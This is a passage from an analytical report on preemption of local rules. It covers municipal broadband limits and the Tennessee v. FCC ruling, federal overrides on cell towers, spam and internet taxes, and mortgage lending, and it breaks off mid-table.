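In Washington and Minnesota, the companies accepted statewide pay standards and got rid of stricter or less predictable local rules. In Axios' *Uber threatens to pull out of Twin Cities metro* (2024), Uber spokesman Josh Gold argued that the company could accept pay floors in places like Washington and New York because they came with broader compromises that gave companies some certainty about drivers' contractor status. Minnesota's deal gave them less certainty about that, but it removed the Minneapolis ordinance.

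The case that drivers gained from statewide rules is strongest for benefits that only a state can readily provide. Seattle couldn't have put drivers into Washington's workers' compensation system or given itself immunity from federal antitrust law. Statewide rules also help drivers in suburbs and smaller cities. Those drivers lost little when their councils lost power over ride-hailing, because the councils hadn't been using it and might never have.

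The argument that cities lost is that, after the deal, they can't change the rules when companies find ways around them. When companies in New York City used lockouts to reduce what they owed, the commission could change its rules. If companies find a similar way around Washington's rates, Seattle can't respond with a new ordinance, and drivers have to persuade the state legislature or its labor department. The City and County of San Francisco (2024) and other local governments made a related argument to the California Supreme Court, writing that local governments often have to provide additional support when workers lack protections.

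A city's leverage also depends on who runs its state. Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in both Washington and Minnesota when those states made their deals, and many legislators wanted drivers to earn more. Austin didn't have that support in the Texas legislature, and its drivers got no pay floor.

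## State limits on city-owned broadband networks

Longmont, the Colorado city whose fracking ban the state's supreme court struck down in 2016, also sells internet service. A 2005 state law barred Colorado cities from offering broadband without a public vote, and Longmont's voters backed a city-owned network, NextLight, in 2011. By February 2025 more than 28,000 homes and businesses relied on it, about two-thirds of the city, according to Bauer and Herpolsheimer's *Five Year Review* (2025), which summarizes research by the National League of Cities and Temple University.

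With broadband, states have stopped cities from providing a service themselves, whereas in Denton, Austin and Minneapolis they cancelled city rules for private companies. This weakens the argument drillers and ride-hailing companies made against a patchwork of local rules, because Longmont's network gives cable companies a competitor but no new rules to follow. Limits on city broadband are also harder for residents to notice. Denton's voters saw the state cancel a ban they had just passed, but people in a city that never built a network may not know that state law discouraged one.

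### Bans, votes, boundaries and prices

The usual lists overstate how many states ban city-owned broadband outright. Campus Technology's *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States* (2016) named five states whose statutes prohibited it: Missouri, Nebraska, Nevada, Texas and Washington. Nebraska's law comes closest to a complete ban, since it bars every public body except power suppliers from selling broadband, either to households or wholesale. Nevada's ban applies only to cities with at least 25,000 people and counties with at least 55,000.

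Missouri and Texas keep cities out of telecommunications, but Missouri exempts "Internet-type" services and Texas lets home-rule cities sell "data services". North Kansas City, Missouri, gives its residents free fiber internet, and Pharr, Texas, sells a fast connection for $25 a month. Both examples come from Gonsalves's survey *The State of State Preemption*, updated in October 2024. Gonsalves writes for Community Networks, a project of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for city networks.

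Other states allow city-owned networks but make them difficult to start. In 2016, six states required cities to hold a referendum first. Minnesota required 65 percent approval, a larger share than voted for Denton's fracking ban.

Alabama, North Carolina and Tennessee confined city networks to the city limits or to an existing utility's territory. These boundaries matter because much of a network's cost is fixed, so each additional subscriber lowers the cost per person. Opelika, Alabama, finished its network in 2014 and tried three times to change the state law so that it could serve neighboring Auburn. All three attempts failed, and in 2018 the city announced a $14 million sale to a private company, according to *Municipal Broadband Remains Roadblocked In 16 States* (2024) by BroadbandNow, a website that compares internet providers.

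Some states give private companies the first chance to build. A Pennsylvania city that wants to sell broadband must first ask the local telephone company to provide it. The company has two months to agree and 14 months from the request to deliver. The city may judge the company's service only by its speed, not by its price or how many homes it reaches. In Michigan, a city must invite bids and may build its own network only if it receives fewer than three qualified bids.

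Several states regulate the finances of city-owned networks. Florida requires a plan under which revenue covers operating costs and debt payments within four years. Louisiana, North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia and Wisconsin have required cities to set prices as if they had some of a private company's costs. For example, if a city can deliver service for $50 a month and a private company in the same town would pay another $15 in taxes, fees and financing costs, the city must charge at least $65. Gonsalves points out that Louisiana and Wisconsin have no agreed method for calculating the figure, which leaves cities exposed to lawsuits over it.

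### The companies' case and the cities' case

Telephone and cable companies lobbied for many of these laws. After Philadelphia announced a citywide Wi-Fi network in 2004, Verizon and Comcast, neither of which had bid on the project, led a publicity campaign against it, according to BroadbandNow. Pennsylvania legislators passed the law that gives telephone companies the first chance to provide service.

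Telecommunications companies have also defended existing limits. A 2021 bill to repeal Montana's limits passed two early votes in the state House, then failed on the last one when dozens of supporters switched sides. Its sponsor, Rep. Kelly Kortum, blamed late lobbying by the companies, according to Community Networks' *The State of State Preemption*, a 2021 edition of the survey that Gonsalves later updated. The article also reports that the largest providers spent $234 million on lobbying and federal elections during one two-year Congress, but that total covers every federal issue they cared about, so it is weak evidence about state broadband laws.

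Supporters of limits mainly argue that city networks compete unfairly. A city may pay no taxes on its network, can use money from its other services to cover losses, and may control the streets and poles that its rivals need. Supporters also argue that taxpayers bear the loss if a network fails, and that cities are bad at running broadband networks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Community Networks describes as industry-backed, has argued that most local governments have "neither the competence nor the economies of scale" to match private providers.

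Cities reply that private companies skip places where they can't make enough money and that a second or third provider forces the others to improve. When South Carolina's broadband office toured the state to plan its use of federal money, residents complained that companies had no interest in unprofitable areas and behaved like monopolies where they did operate.

Fairness is a good reason to make a city pay the equivalent of taxes and keep separate accounts for its network. The risk to taxpayers is a good reason to require a feasibility study, and perhaps a referendum. Neither does much to justify a rule that bars a solvent network from serving a neighboring town that has asked for service, or Pennsylvania's rule, which lets a telephone company block a city network by promising to provide the requested speed.

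### Chattanooga and Wilson

The two cities that took this dispute to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) both had successful networks. Chattanooga's city-owned electric utility, the Electric Power Board (EPB), serves a 600-square-mile area that reaches into Georgia. In 2010 it became the first provider in the country to offer gigabit service (one billion bits per second) to all its customers. About 63,000 of its 170,000 electricity customers, or 37 percent, subscribed to its fiber services. These figures are from the record summarized in *State of North Carolina v. FCC* (2016), a decision by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that is usually known as *Tennessee v. FCC*.

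Tennessee had authorized city-owned broadband networks in 1999, but only for cities that own an electric utility, and only within the utility's service area. People just outside EPB's territory lived in what EPB's supporters called a "digital desert". They repeatedly asked the utility to extend its network, but state law forbade it.

The public broadband network in Wilson, North Carolina, began as a fiber link between city buildings in 2005. Residents, businesses and medical facilities asked to join, and in 2006 the council voted unanimously to build a public network, later named Greenlight. In 2011 the state legislature passed an act "Regulating Local Government Competition with Private Business". It confined city networks to city limits, required payments in place of taxes, barred cities from supporting the networks with other city funds and made them factor private companies' costs into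 their prices. A city that wanted a new network also had to hold hearings, win a special election and invite private partners to bid. Federal regulators estimated that these steps could take about 27 months before a city could launch a project.

The 2011 act exempted existing networks, but Wilson would have lost its exemption if it expanded beyond its borders. The city already sold electricity in five other counties whose residents wanted Greenlight. Another exemption covered "unserved" areas, defined as census blocks where at least half the households had no high-speed service except by satellite. The regulators found that a city couldn't realistically collect the information needed to prove an area was unserved.

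### The Supreme Court reads "any entity"

The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) that section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 doesn't stop states from keeping their own cities out of the telecommunications market. The section says that no state or local law may prohibit "any entity" from providing a telecommunications service. After Missouri passed a law in 1997 that kept its cities out, the Missouri Municipal League asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to override it. The FCC concluded that section 253 didn't cover limits on a state's own cities. A federal appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the FCC's position, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004) explained.

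The cities' reading was reasonable, since a city is an entity in ordinary English. Justice David Souter answered that Congress would have said "public" if it had meant to include cities, and that there was "no convention of omitting the modifiers" public and private when a law covers both (quoted in American City & County, *Bans on local telecom service are upheld*).

The Court was also concerned that cancelling state bans would create a "national crazy quilt", because cities could enter the business only in states that had given them the power to do so. Even if federal law cancelled Missouri's ban, a Missouri city would still need a state law granting that power, because "freedom is not authority". A federal law that gave cities the power directly would come between a state and its own subdivisions, and the Court required Congress to state plainly that it wanted that.

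The federal government had sided with Missouri. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners*, written jointly with the FCC's lawyers, called preemption of such laws "a serious intrusion on state sovereignty". Eleven years later, the FCC itself tried to preempt two state laws on city networks.

### The FCC's order and the clear-statement rule

On February 26, 2015, the FCC voted 3–2 to grant Chattanooga's petition in full and Wilson's in part (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2015). The agency relied on section 706 of the 1996 act, which directs it to speed up broadband deployment by "removing barriers to infrastructure investment" and promoting competition.

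To get around *Nixon*, the FCC distinguished between state bans on city broadband and state restrictions on cities already allowed to sell it. It accepted that a state could impose a ban, since that was a decision about the powers of local government. But it treated rules on where cities could expand or what they must charge as communications policy, and claimed authority over them.

Tennessee and North Carolina sued, and in August 2016 the Sixth Circuit reversed the order. Its reasoning went as follows:

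1. No federal law tells an internet provider how large an area to serve, what to charge or how quickly to build. Federal law leaves those choices to the provider.
2. When the provider is a city, either the city or its state can make the choices. Tennessee and North Carolina had made them by statute.
3. The FCC's order didn't require Chattanooga or Wilson to expand. It only moved the decision from the state to the city.
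4. Cities are "convenient agencies" of their states, so a state normally decides for its cities much as a board of directors decides for a company.
5. Under *Nixon*, a federal agency can rearrange that relationship only if Congress has clearly authorized it.
6. Section 706 doesn't mention city-owned providers or a state's control of its cities. It is less specific than "any entity", which the Supreme Court had already found too vague.

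The FCC therefore had no power to issue the order. Congress had explicitly mentioned local governments elsewhere in the 1996 act, where it limited how they may treat cell towers.

The judges also rejected the FCC's distinction between banning city networks and limiting them. Under the FCC's approach, a state could ban its cities from offering broadband but couldn't allow it with conditions, which the court thought just as strange as the results that worried the justices in *Nixon*. In practice, a legislature that feared the FCC would override its conditions might ban city networks entirely, which would have left EPB's customers worse off.

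Judge Helene White agreed about the boundaries, the elections and the hearings but dissented on one provision. She thought that making Wilson include a private company's costs in its prices had little to do with how North Carolina organizes its government. She considered that requirement "exclusively regulatory and commercial", so in her view the FCC could preempt it without a clear statement from Congress. White's approach seems more precise, but it would require judges to sort each clause of a state law by its main purpose, which is difficult when a clause serves several purposes.

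Chattanooga's home-rule status did not affect the outcome, because it limited the legislature's power over the city under Tennessee's constitution, and nobody had challenged the broadband law on that ground. The court left open whether Congress could let the FCC override state limits on city networks if it said so clearly enough. It also left open what would happen if a federal rule required all providers to serve at least 50 square miles and a state confined its cities to 25. Those rules would directly conflict, but the FCC's order contained no such service requirement.

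The judges did not endorse the state laws, and said they didn't question the public benefits the FCC had identified. Tennessee's attorney general, Herbert Slatery, likewise said the case "was not about access to broadband" but about federal power over the state (Tennessee Attorney General 2016). Even so, the decision cleared the way for more than a dozen other states to enforce similar laws, according to Fortune (2016).

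After the ruling, North Carolina's legislature let Wilson serve the nearby town of Pinetops until a private company arrived. Suddenlink then entered the market, and Wilson had to shut off its gigabit service there. In 2017 Tennessee's legislators considered a bill that would have let city networks expand. They instead passed one offering $45 million in subsidies to private providers, according to a report quoted by Vice.

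Congress could have supplied the clear statement. In March 2021 Democrats introduced the Community Broadband Act, which would have stopped states from banning or limiting city networks, a month after Republicans introduced a package that would have banned them nationwide. The infrastructure law that passed that November included $42.5 billion for new networks and required states to ensure that cities could take part. But Gonsalves reports that states with limits still received their shares, and that neither Congress nor the agency in charge enforced that requirement. The Trump administration has since tried to use the FCC and federal broadband grants against state AI laws.

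### Evidence on prices, service and failures

The best price evidence in the FCC's record came from Wilson. After Greenlight opened, Time Warner Cable held its rates steady there while raising them in places without such competition. That comparison helps rule out a company-wide pricing decision, though Wilson may have differed from those places in other ways. In Chattanooga, Comcast had raised its rates sharply for years, but after EPB entered, Comcast stopped the increases and later cut its rates. This compares only one city before and after, so something else might explain part of the change. Time Warner, Comcast and AT&T all offered faster downloads after the city networks arrived.

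The record also contains some evidence on whether public networks drive out private investment. Greenlight had 33.7 percent of its market, which the FCC took as proof that private companies still had room, and the existing companies upgraded their service instead of leaving. But the record contains little evidence on whether companies avoid towns where they expect the city to build a network. Both cities were also successful enough to ask for permission to expand, so their results don't show how a typical city network performs.

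Comparisons between states cover more places but are harder to interpret. BroadbandNow's *2020 Report* (2020) found that internet prices were lower on average in states without limits on city networks. But population density, incomes and the number of private rivals also affect prices, and a simple average doesn't separate their effects from the law's. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that the limits raise prices.

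North Carolina has had no new city network since its 2011 law took effect, according to Gonsalves, which is the clearest sign that limits reduce the number of networks. In South Carolina, no local government has even filed to have an area declared unserved, the step that would allow it to sell service there. But the law isn't always the reason a state lacks city networks. Of the four states where BroadbandNow found none in 2024 (Arizona, Mississippi, Nebraska and North Dakota), only Nebraska restricts them. Tennessee also restricts them, but it has EPB and a network under construction in Knoxville that Gonsalves expects to become the largest city-owned one in the country.

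Chattanooga's supporters credit the network with new jobs and businesses. The Sixth Circuit repeated those findings and added that the revenue helped raise EPB's bond rating to AA+ in 2012. The court's summary doesn't compare Chattanooga with similar cities, so it can't show how many of the jobs would have come without the network. EPB also built the internet business partly to take advantage of its smart electricity grid, and the grid may account for some of the gains.

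Some city networks have failed. Philadelphia went ahead with its Wi-Fi plan in partnership with the internet company EarthLink, but in 2010 the city bought the equipment back and kept it for government use. Opelika's sale of its network is harder to interpret. It could show that small cities struggle to run networks, or that Alabama's limit on where the network could operate kept it from reaching enough customers. In a post on its *state preemption* page, Community Networks objected that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had drawn conclusions about all city networks from very few of them. The same objection applies to arguments for city networks that rest on Chattanooga and Wilson.

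In the FCC proceeding, opponents argued that city networks fail at a high rate. The agency rejected their evidence and said section 706 required it to find only that removing the barrier was likely to increase deployment or competition, not that any particular network would succeed. That test is sensible for a regulator, but it does little to reassure taxpayers whose city has borrowed to build a network. A city that already runs an electric utility probably takes less risk, since it has poles, customers and a billing system. This is a plausible rationale for Tennessee's rule that only such cities may sell broadband, but it doesn't justify stopping EPB from selling outside its territory.

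### Four states change their minds

Colorado's 2005 law let any community exempt itself by a local vote. Over 120 did, usually by large margins, Gonsalves reports. Fort Collins opted out in 2015, started building in 2018 and by 2023 could serve every home and business in the city. Its network later exceeded 20,000 subscribers, with gigabit service at $70 a month, according to another post on Community Networks' *state preemption* page. In May 2023 Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that removed the election requirement.

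The opt-out votes seem to have made repeal easy. Each one required local officials to explain the issue to residents, and a law that so many places had rejected was hard to defend as what the state wanted. In North Carolina, a vote removes one obstacle for a city, but the act's pricing rules and boundaries still apply. The exemption for existing networks also gave cities like Wilson less reason to campaign against the rest of the act, as long as they stayed within their borders.

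Arkansas and Washington acted earlier, after the pandemic had moved schools and offices online. In February 2021 both chambers of Arkansas's Republican-dominated legislature voted unanimously to let local governments provide broadband and to give them more ways to finance it. That May, Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, signed two bills, one of which removed all of the state's restrictions. Federal broadband money was also becoming available, and a state that barred its cities from providing service risked having fewer applicants for that money. In June 2021 Ohio nearly adopted an effective ban on city networks through an anonymous amendment to its budget. Legislators removed the amendment after the Republican governor, local officials and residents opposed it.

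Minnesota followed in May 2024, when a clause in a large commerce bill repealed two statutes. One was a telephone exchange law more than a century old, whose supermajority requirement officials had interpreted to cover broadband. The other let a city build internet facilities only where no private company offered service. Minnesota lifted these limits on its cities in the same month that it cancelled Minneapolis's ride-hailing rules.

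### Counting the states

Published counts of states that restrict municipal broadband fell from 26 in 2019 to 16 in 2024, but much of that drop came from changes in method. The Benton Institute's *Municipal Broadband Is Roadblocked Or Outlawed In 26 States* (2019) reproduced BroadbandNow's figure, which BroadbandNow later gave as 25. Community Networks counted 19 at about the same time, using a law firm's list of laws that actively prevent cities from investing. In *Preemption Detente*, Community Networks objected that BroadbandNow had used broader criteria and had included California, which removed its restriction in 2018. BroadbandNow agreed in *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* that its broader definition explained the difference, but defended that definition. By 2021 BroadbandNow was separating serious limits from lesser ones.

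| Year | BroadbandNow, serious limits | BroadbandNow, lesser barriers | Community Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 or 26 in all | not separated | 19 |
| 2020 | 22 in all | not separated | 19 |
| 2021 | 18 | 5 | 17 |
| 2022 | 17 | 4 | no count |
| 2024 | 16 | 3 | 16 |

BroadbandNow counted 23 states with either serious or lesser barriers in 2021 and 19 in 2024, a much smaller decline than the headlines suggest. Colorado's repeal didn't change the number of states with serious barriers because BroadbandNow already treated the state's law as a lesser one, and Community Networks also seems to have left Colorado off its list. BroadbandNow dropped Arkansas after a partial rollback, but Community Networks' *BroadbandNow Report on Muni Broadband Well Intentioned, But Off* argued that the state still had tighter rules than many that remained on the list.

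Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research uses a third definition, which counts limits from court decisions and attorney general opinions as well as statutes. Using its data, Bauer and Herpolsheimer report that city broadband and elections were the only subjects on which fewer states preempted local governments at the end of 2024 than in 2019.

The 16 states on Gonsalves's October 2024 list are Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia and Wisconsin. Community Networks was still directing readers to that list in December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *State Broadband Bills of 2025* (2026) reports that state legislatures considered more than 600 broadband bills in 2025, but that the most successful dealt with permits, access to utility poles and theft from networks.

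Some cities have built networks under the remaining limits. In November 2026, Holland, Michigan, connected the first subscribers to a citywide fiber network after more than a decade of study, debate and opposition from existing providers (Community Networks' *Holland, Michigan's Long-Awaited Community Fiber Network Goes Live*). Michigan's bidding rule was still on the 2024 list. In Tallahassee, Florida, the November 2026 city elections revived hopes for a city-owned network, which would have to meet the state's four-year test.

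## When Washington overrode state and local rules on cell towers, spam, internet taxes and lending

Congress has never overridden local fracking or ride-hailing rules wholesale, and the FCC's 2015 order overriding state limits on city broadband in Chattanooga and Wilson failed in court. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 keeps federal regulators out of gas production, and when Congress exempted most fracking from federal rules on underground injection in 2005, it left state and local limits in place. The federal overrides on cell towers, spam, internet taxes and mortgage lending are therefore better evidence of how a federal override works, and their results varied widely.

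### Cell towers

In the mid-1990s mobile phone companies needed thousands of new towers, and many towns didn't want them. Congress could have given the siting decisions to the FCC. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996 it left them with local governments but limited how those governments could decide. Section 332(c)(7) of the amended communications law has the heading "Preservation of local zoning authority", and the text in the City of Albany's *Federal Telecommunications Act of 1996* begins by leaving decisions about the placement and construction of wireless facilities to states and localities. Four main limits follow:

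- Local rules may not "unreasonably discriminate" among companies that offer equivalent services.
- They may not prohibit wireless service or have the effect of prohibiting it.
- Officials must decide applications within a reasonable time, and must put a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence.
- Officials may not refuse a tower because of its radio emissions if it meets the FCC's emission limits.

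Towns cannot set stricter limits on radio emissions than the federal ones. No federal standard covers a tower's height, looks or location, so each town writes its own rules, and a company that thinks a town went too far can sue. According to the Congressional Research Service (2013), the federal ban on discriminating between companies still lets towns consider visual, aesthetic and safety concerns under ordinary zoning. The legislators who wrote the ban gave the example of a town that permits a tower in a commercial district but refuses a competitor's 50-foot tower in a residential one.

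Much then depended on what counts as "the effect of prohibiting" service. Section 253, the provision in the Missouri broadband case, uses nearly the same words, which the FCC interpreted in a 1997 payphone dispute. The FCC let stand a local ban on outdoor payphones on private property. It found that the ban didn't "materially inhibit" the service because companies could still install phones indoors, or outdoors on public land. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit added that a rule must actually have this effect, and that the mere possibility isn't enough.

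The requirement to decide within a reasonable time was hard to enforce without a specific deadline. In 2009 the FCC gave local governments 90 days to decide on equipment for existing structures and 150 days for everything else. If a town missed the deadline, the company could sue, and the judge would presume that the town had broken the law unless it could justify the delay. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to set these deadlines.

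The fifth generation of mobile service, 5G, made local permits matter much more. Its signals are fast but don't travel far, so companies need many small transmitters, called small cells, often on utility poles and streetlights. In 2018 the FCC issued two orders that tightened the limits on local governments:

- **Deadlines.** They fell to 60 days for existing structures and 90 days for new ones, and now covered every permit a company needed, not only zoning approval.
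- **Fees.** A city could charge no more than its reasonable costs. The FCC would presume that fees were lawful up to $500 for an application and $270 a year for each small cell.
- **Appearance.** Rules on looks had to be reasonable, no more burdensome than the rules for other infrastructure, and objective and published in advance.
- **Moratoria on construction.** A local halt to 5G construction, whether announced or just practiced, was unlawful if it effectively prohibited service.

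The fee limits had the clearest financial effect. AT&T told the FCC that it couldn't build in Portland, Oregon, because the city charged between $3,500 and $7,500 a year for each small cell. At those rates, a hundred small cells would have cost at least $350,000 a year, compared with $27,000 at the FCC's presumptive rate.

Portland and dozens of other local governments sued. In *City of Portland v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld the FCC's deadlines, fee limits and ban on construction moratoria. The judges rejected the cities' Tenth Amendment claims, which rested on the same constitutional principle as the anti-commandeering rule. They also rejected the argument that the FCC had to show that each fee actually prohibited service. They thought it nearly impossible to examine the fees of 89,000 state and local governments one at a time. The FCC had found that high fees in big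 cities used up money that companies would otherwise spend elsewhere. It relied partly on a study, named for the fiber-optic cable maker Corning, that estimated lower fees could move $2.4 billion into areas that hadn't been worth serving.

Judge Daniel Bress dissented on fees because he thought the FCC hadn't explained why every fee above cost amounts to an effective prohibition. His reading seems closer to the statute, because a city that spends $300 a year on a small cell and charges $400 is unlikely to keep anybody out. But the majority had the stronger practical argument, since neither the cities nor the dissent offered a test that the FCC could apply to so many governments.

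The cities won on rules about the appearance of equipment. The judges struck down the FCC's "no more burdensome" rule because Congress had barred only unreasonable discrimination, and the rule would have barred reasonable distinctions too. They also struck down the demand for "objective" standards, which would have invalidated ordinary rules requiring equipment to fit the character of a neighborhood. *Ninth Circuit Upholds FCC's 2018 Small Cell, Local Moratoria, and One-Touch Make-Ready* (Browne, Galloway and Seiver, 2020) described this as the FCC's one defeat, while *Court Restores Local Discretion Over Design Standards Involving Small Cell Wireless Facilities* (League of California Cities, 2020) called it an important victory. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

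Section 253 helped the FCC defend its small-cell orders, although it had not helped Missouri's cities. The orders limited what cities could do to private companies but left each state's control over its cities alone, so the clear-statement rule wasn't an obstacle. The FCC also had specific statutory text to rely on, and it lost on the point where it departed from that text.

Courts would defer less to a new FCC order. The Ninth Circuit deferred to the agency's reading of ambiguous terms, as precedent then required, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. In 2025 it also held that trial judges deciding ordinary lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretations.

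The FCC is nevertheless trying to extend the 2018 approach. In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who had led the work on small cells, said "Those reforms worked", though he was judging his own policy. In June 2026 the FCC proposed consistent rules for local reviews and fees on wired networks (FCC, 2026). The agency would presume that a government that took longer than four months to act on an application had effectively prohibited service, according to Law360's *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*. Lightfoot (2026), in *FCC Proposal Could Reshape How Cities Manage Wireline Deployment*, warned on behalf of Minnesota's cities that the plan could significantly limit how they manage their streets. In *Oppose FCC Preemption*, the National Association of Counties (NACo) also objects to a ban on conditional permits, which many towns use for gas wells.

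Congress is considering its own bill, H.R. 2289. Community Networks' *Local Governments Strongly Oppose The American Broadband Deployment Act* reports that local governments opposing the bill argue the FCC already has enough power to deal with the rare town that obstructs construction. From 2018 to 2020, many cities had argued that the FCC was claiming too much power.

### Gas pipelines and power lines

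Congress gave the federal government much more power over gas pipelines than over cell towers. A company that wants to build an interstate pipeline applies to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and if FERC approves the route, a county can't use zoning to block it. Since 1947, federal law has also let approved companies force landowners to sell the land they need for a pipeline, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that this includes state-owned land. States keep some influence through federal environmental law. In 2016, for example, New York blocked the Constitution Pipeline by refusing it a certificate under the Clean Water Act.

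Interstate power lines work almost the opposite way, because each state along the route decides whether to approve the line. In 2005 Congress let FERC approve lines in federally designated corridors if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. A federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that refusing a line didn't count as withholding approval, so FERC could act only when a state failed to decide. Another appeals court threw out the corridors in 2011. Congress changed the law in 2021 to let FERC act after a refusal, but by the end of 2024 FERC hadn't approved any lines this way. A note from the law firm Bracewell (2026) cites the fights over pipelines and power lines as precedents for a federal override of local data center bans. The two are very different precedents, because the federal power over power lines is a backup that depends on several agencies and a state's failure to act,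 which makes it slow to use and easy to challenge.

### Spam

In September 2003 California passed probably the country's strictest law against unsolicited commercial email. It required advertisers to get consent before emailing anyone in California and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message, up to $1 million per incident. On December 16 President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode the consent requirement. Both laws were due to take effect on January 1, 2004, so the requirement never applied.

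Congress argued that an email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so an honest business couldn't know which state's spam rules applied to a message. That is a better case for uniform rules than the ones drillers and ride-hailing companies made, because a driller knows which city its well is in and Uber can see where a car is through its app. The Senate passed the spam bill 97 to 0, and the House passed an amended version 392 to 5.

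The federal standard lets advertisers send the first message without permission. They must use accurate sender information and honest subject lines, include a postal address, and stop within ten business days if the recipient opts out. If 100 companies each sent a Californian one honest but unwanted advertisement, each could have owed the recipient $1,000 under the state law, but none would break the federal law, and the recipient would have to opt out 100 times. Recipients can't sue under CAN-SPAM, which leaves enforcement mainly to the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and internet providers.

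The federal CAN-SPAM Act supersedes state laws that expressly regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception". Most of the litigation has been about how broadly that exception applies. States also keep their general laws on fraud, trespass and computer crime.

In 2006 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a claim under Oklahoma law over travel advertisements with errors in their sender information. It held that the exception didn't cover immaterial mistakes, since a state could otherwise use trivial errors to bring back the strict regulation that Congress had displaced. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2009 against a Washington man who had collected thousands of marketing emails and made a business of suing over them. In a 2025 case against the clothing chain Old Navy, Washington's supreme court held that the state's ban on misleading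 subject lines covers any false statement in a subject line, including one about when a sale ends. It didn't decide whether federal law preempts lawsuits over such statements.

It is hard to show that the override gave Americans more spam. Junk messages made up most of the world's email for years after 2004, but many came from senders who hid their identities, worked abroad and ignored every law, so California's rule might not have stopped them. Californians clearly did lose their right to sue and their protection from unwanted email sent by legitimate companies, which would have obeyed a consent rule. Congress has kept the override for more than 20 years without adopting a consent rule of its own.

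### Internet access taxes

Of these cases, the Internet Tax Freedom Act came closest to overriding state and local rules without setting a federal standard in their place. Congress passed it in October 1998, when a few states had begun taxing internet subscriptions and companies feared that thousands of local governments would follow. For three years, the act barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access or "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce, such as a special tax on online sales that didn't apply to the same sales in shops. It did not exempt online shopping from sales tax, though many people thought it did. States had trouble collecting sales tax on online purchases because of a separate Supreme Court ruling, which the Court overturned in 2018.

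Congress presented the tax moratorium as time to study the question. It created a commission of government officials and business leaders, which reported in 2000 but couldn't muster the two-thirds majority it needed for formal recommendations. Congress extended the moratorium anyway:

| Year of the law | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Barred new access taxes for three years |
| 2001 | Extended the ban to November 2003 |
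| 2004 | Revived the lapsed ban retroactively, to November 2007 |
| 2007 | Extended it to November 2014 |
| 2014–2015 | Passed several short extensions |
| 2016 | Made it permanent |

The 1998 moratorium let states that already taxed internet access continue, which weakened their opposition, much as exemptions for existing networks weakened opposition to North Carolina's broadband law. Seven states still had such taxes when the exemptions ended. Texas taxed the part of a monthly bill above $25, so a household paying $60 owed up to about $2.89 a month in state and local tax. The 2016 law ended the exemptions in June 2020, less than 22 years after the moratorium began.

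Courts applying the Internet Tax Freedom Act have mostly had to decide what counts as a discriminatory tax. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that made online retailers collect tax if they paid Illinois websites for referrals, because the state didn't require the same of retailers that advertised in the same way in print or on television. In 2022 a Maryland trial judge ruled that the act barred the state's tax on digital advertising, but the state's highest court threw out that decision the next year because the companies hadn't first used the state's tax appeals process.

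The act also changed less than a ban on safety rules would have. A state that can't tax internet access can raise other taxes, and its residents pay lower internet bills. The act is therefore good evidence that repeated renewals can make a temporary federal moratorium permanent, but much weaker evidence that the public would tolerate a regulatory gap for as long.

### Mortgage lending

In the 1990s lenders greatly expanded subprime mortgages, which charge higher rates to borrowers with weaker credit. Some of these loans had terms that made default more likely, such as balloon payments, which require the borrower to pay off a large part of the loan at once, and prepayment penalties, which make it expensive to refinance into a cheaper loan. Congress had restricted the costliest mortgages in 1994, but lenders kept nearly all their loans below the law's thresholds. Engel and McCoy's *Federal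 Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (2012) describes how states and cities responded with their own laws, and how lenders worried about liability organized against them.

North Carolina passed the first state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the federal predatory lending law, although eight of the state laws covered no more loans than the federal law did. The stronger laws restricted risky terms on many more loans, and some required lenders to check that a borrower could repay.

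The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, then displaced these laws without a new act of Congress. In August 2003 it declared that Georgia's law didn't apply to National City Bank or its subprime subsidiary. In February 2004 it exempted all national banks and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage lending. It put little in their place, barring banks from lending mainly on a house's value without regard to the borrower's ability to repay and otherwise relying on guidelines and examinations. In 2007 the Supreme Court agreed that states couldn't regulate national banks' mortgage subsidiaries.

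Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, tested whether the exemption led to more defaults. They examined about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages that lenders had made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors, and tracked missed payments from December 2006 to December 2008. Almost a quarter of the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind. (The numbers here come from this report, and the study appeared in a journal as Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2012), *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws*.)

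The researchers compared national banks with independent mortgage companies in the same states. After 2004, the national banks no longer had to obey strong state laws, but the independents still did. If the national banks' loans got worse by more than the independents' loans, the exemption is a likely cause. The researchers also controlled for credit scores, home prices, unemployment and other risks.

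The clearest result was for fixed-rate refinance loans. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were about 35 percent lower in a state with a strong law than in a state without one. Afterwards they were only 14 percent lower, a rise of about 32 percent in the relative odds. The relative odds for independent companies rose by about 10 percent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives a 20 percent increase in the odds of default, which the researchers attribute to the exemption.

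The banks' products changed too. This table shows the odds that a fixed-rate refinance loan had risky features, where 1 is the level for national banks in states without strong laws:

| Lender, in states with strong laws | 2002–2003 | 2004 | 2005–2006 |
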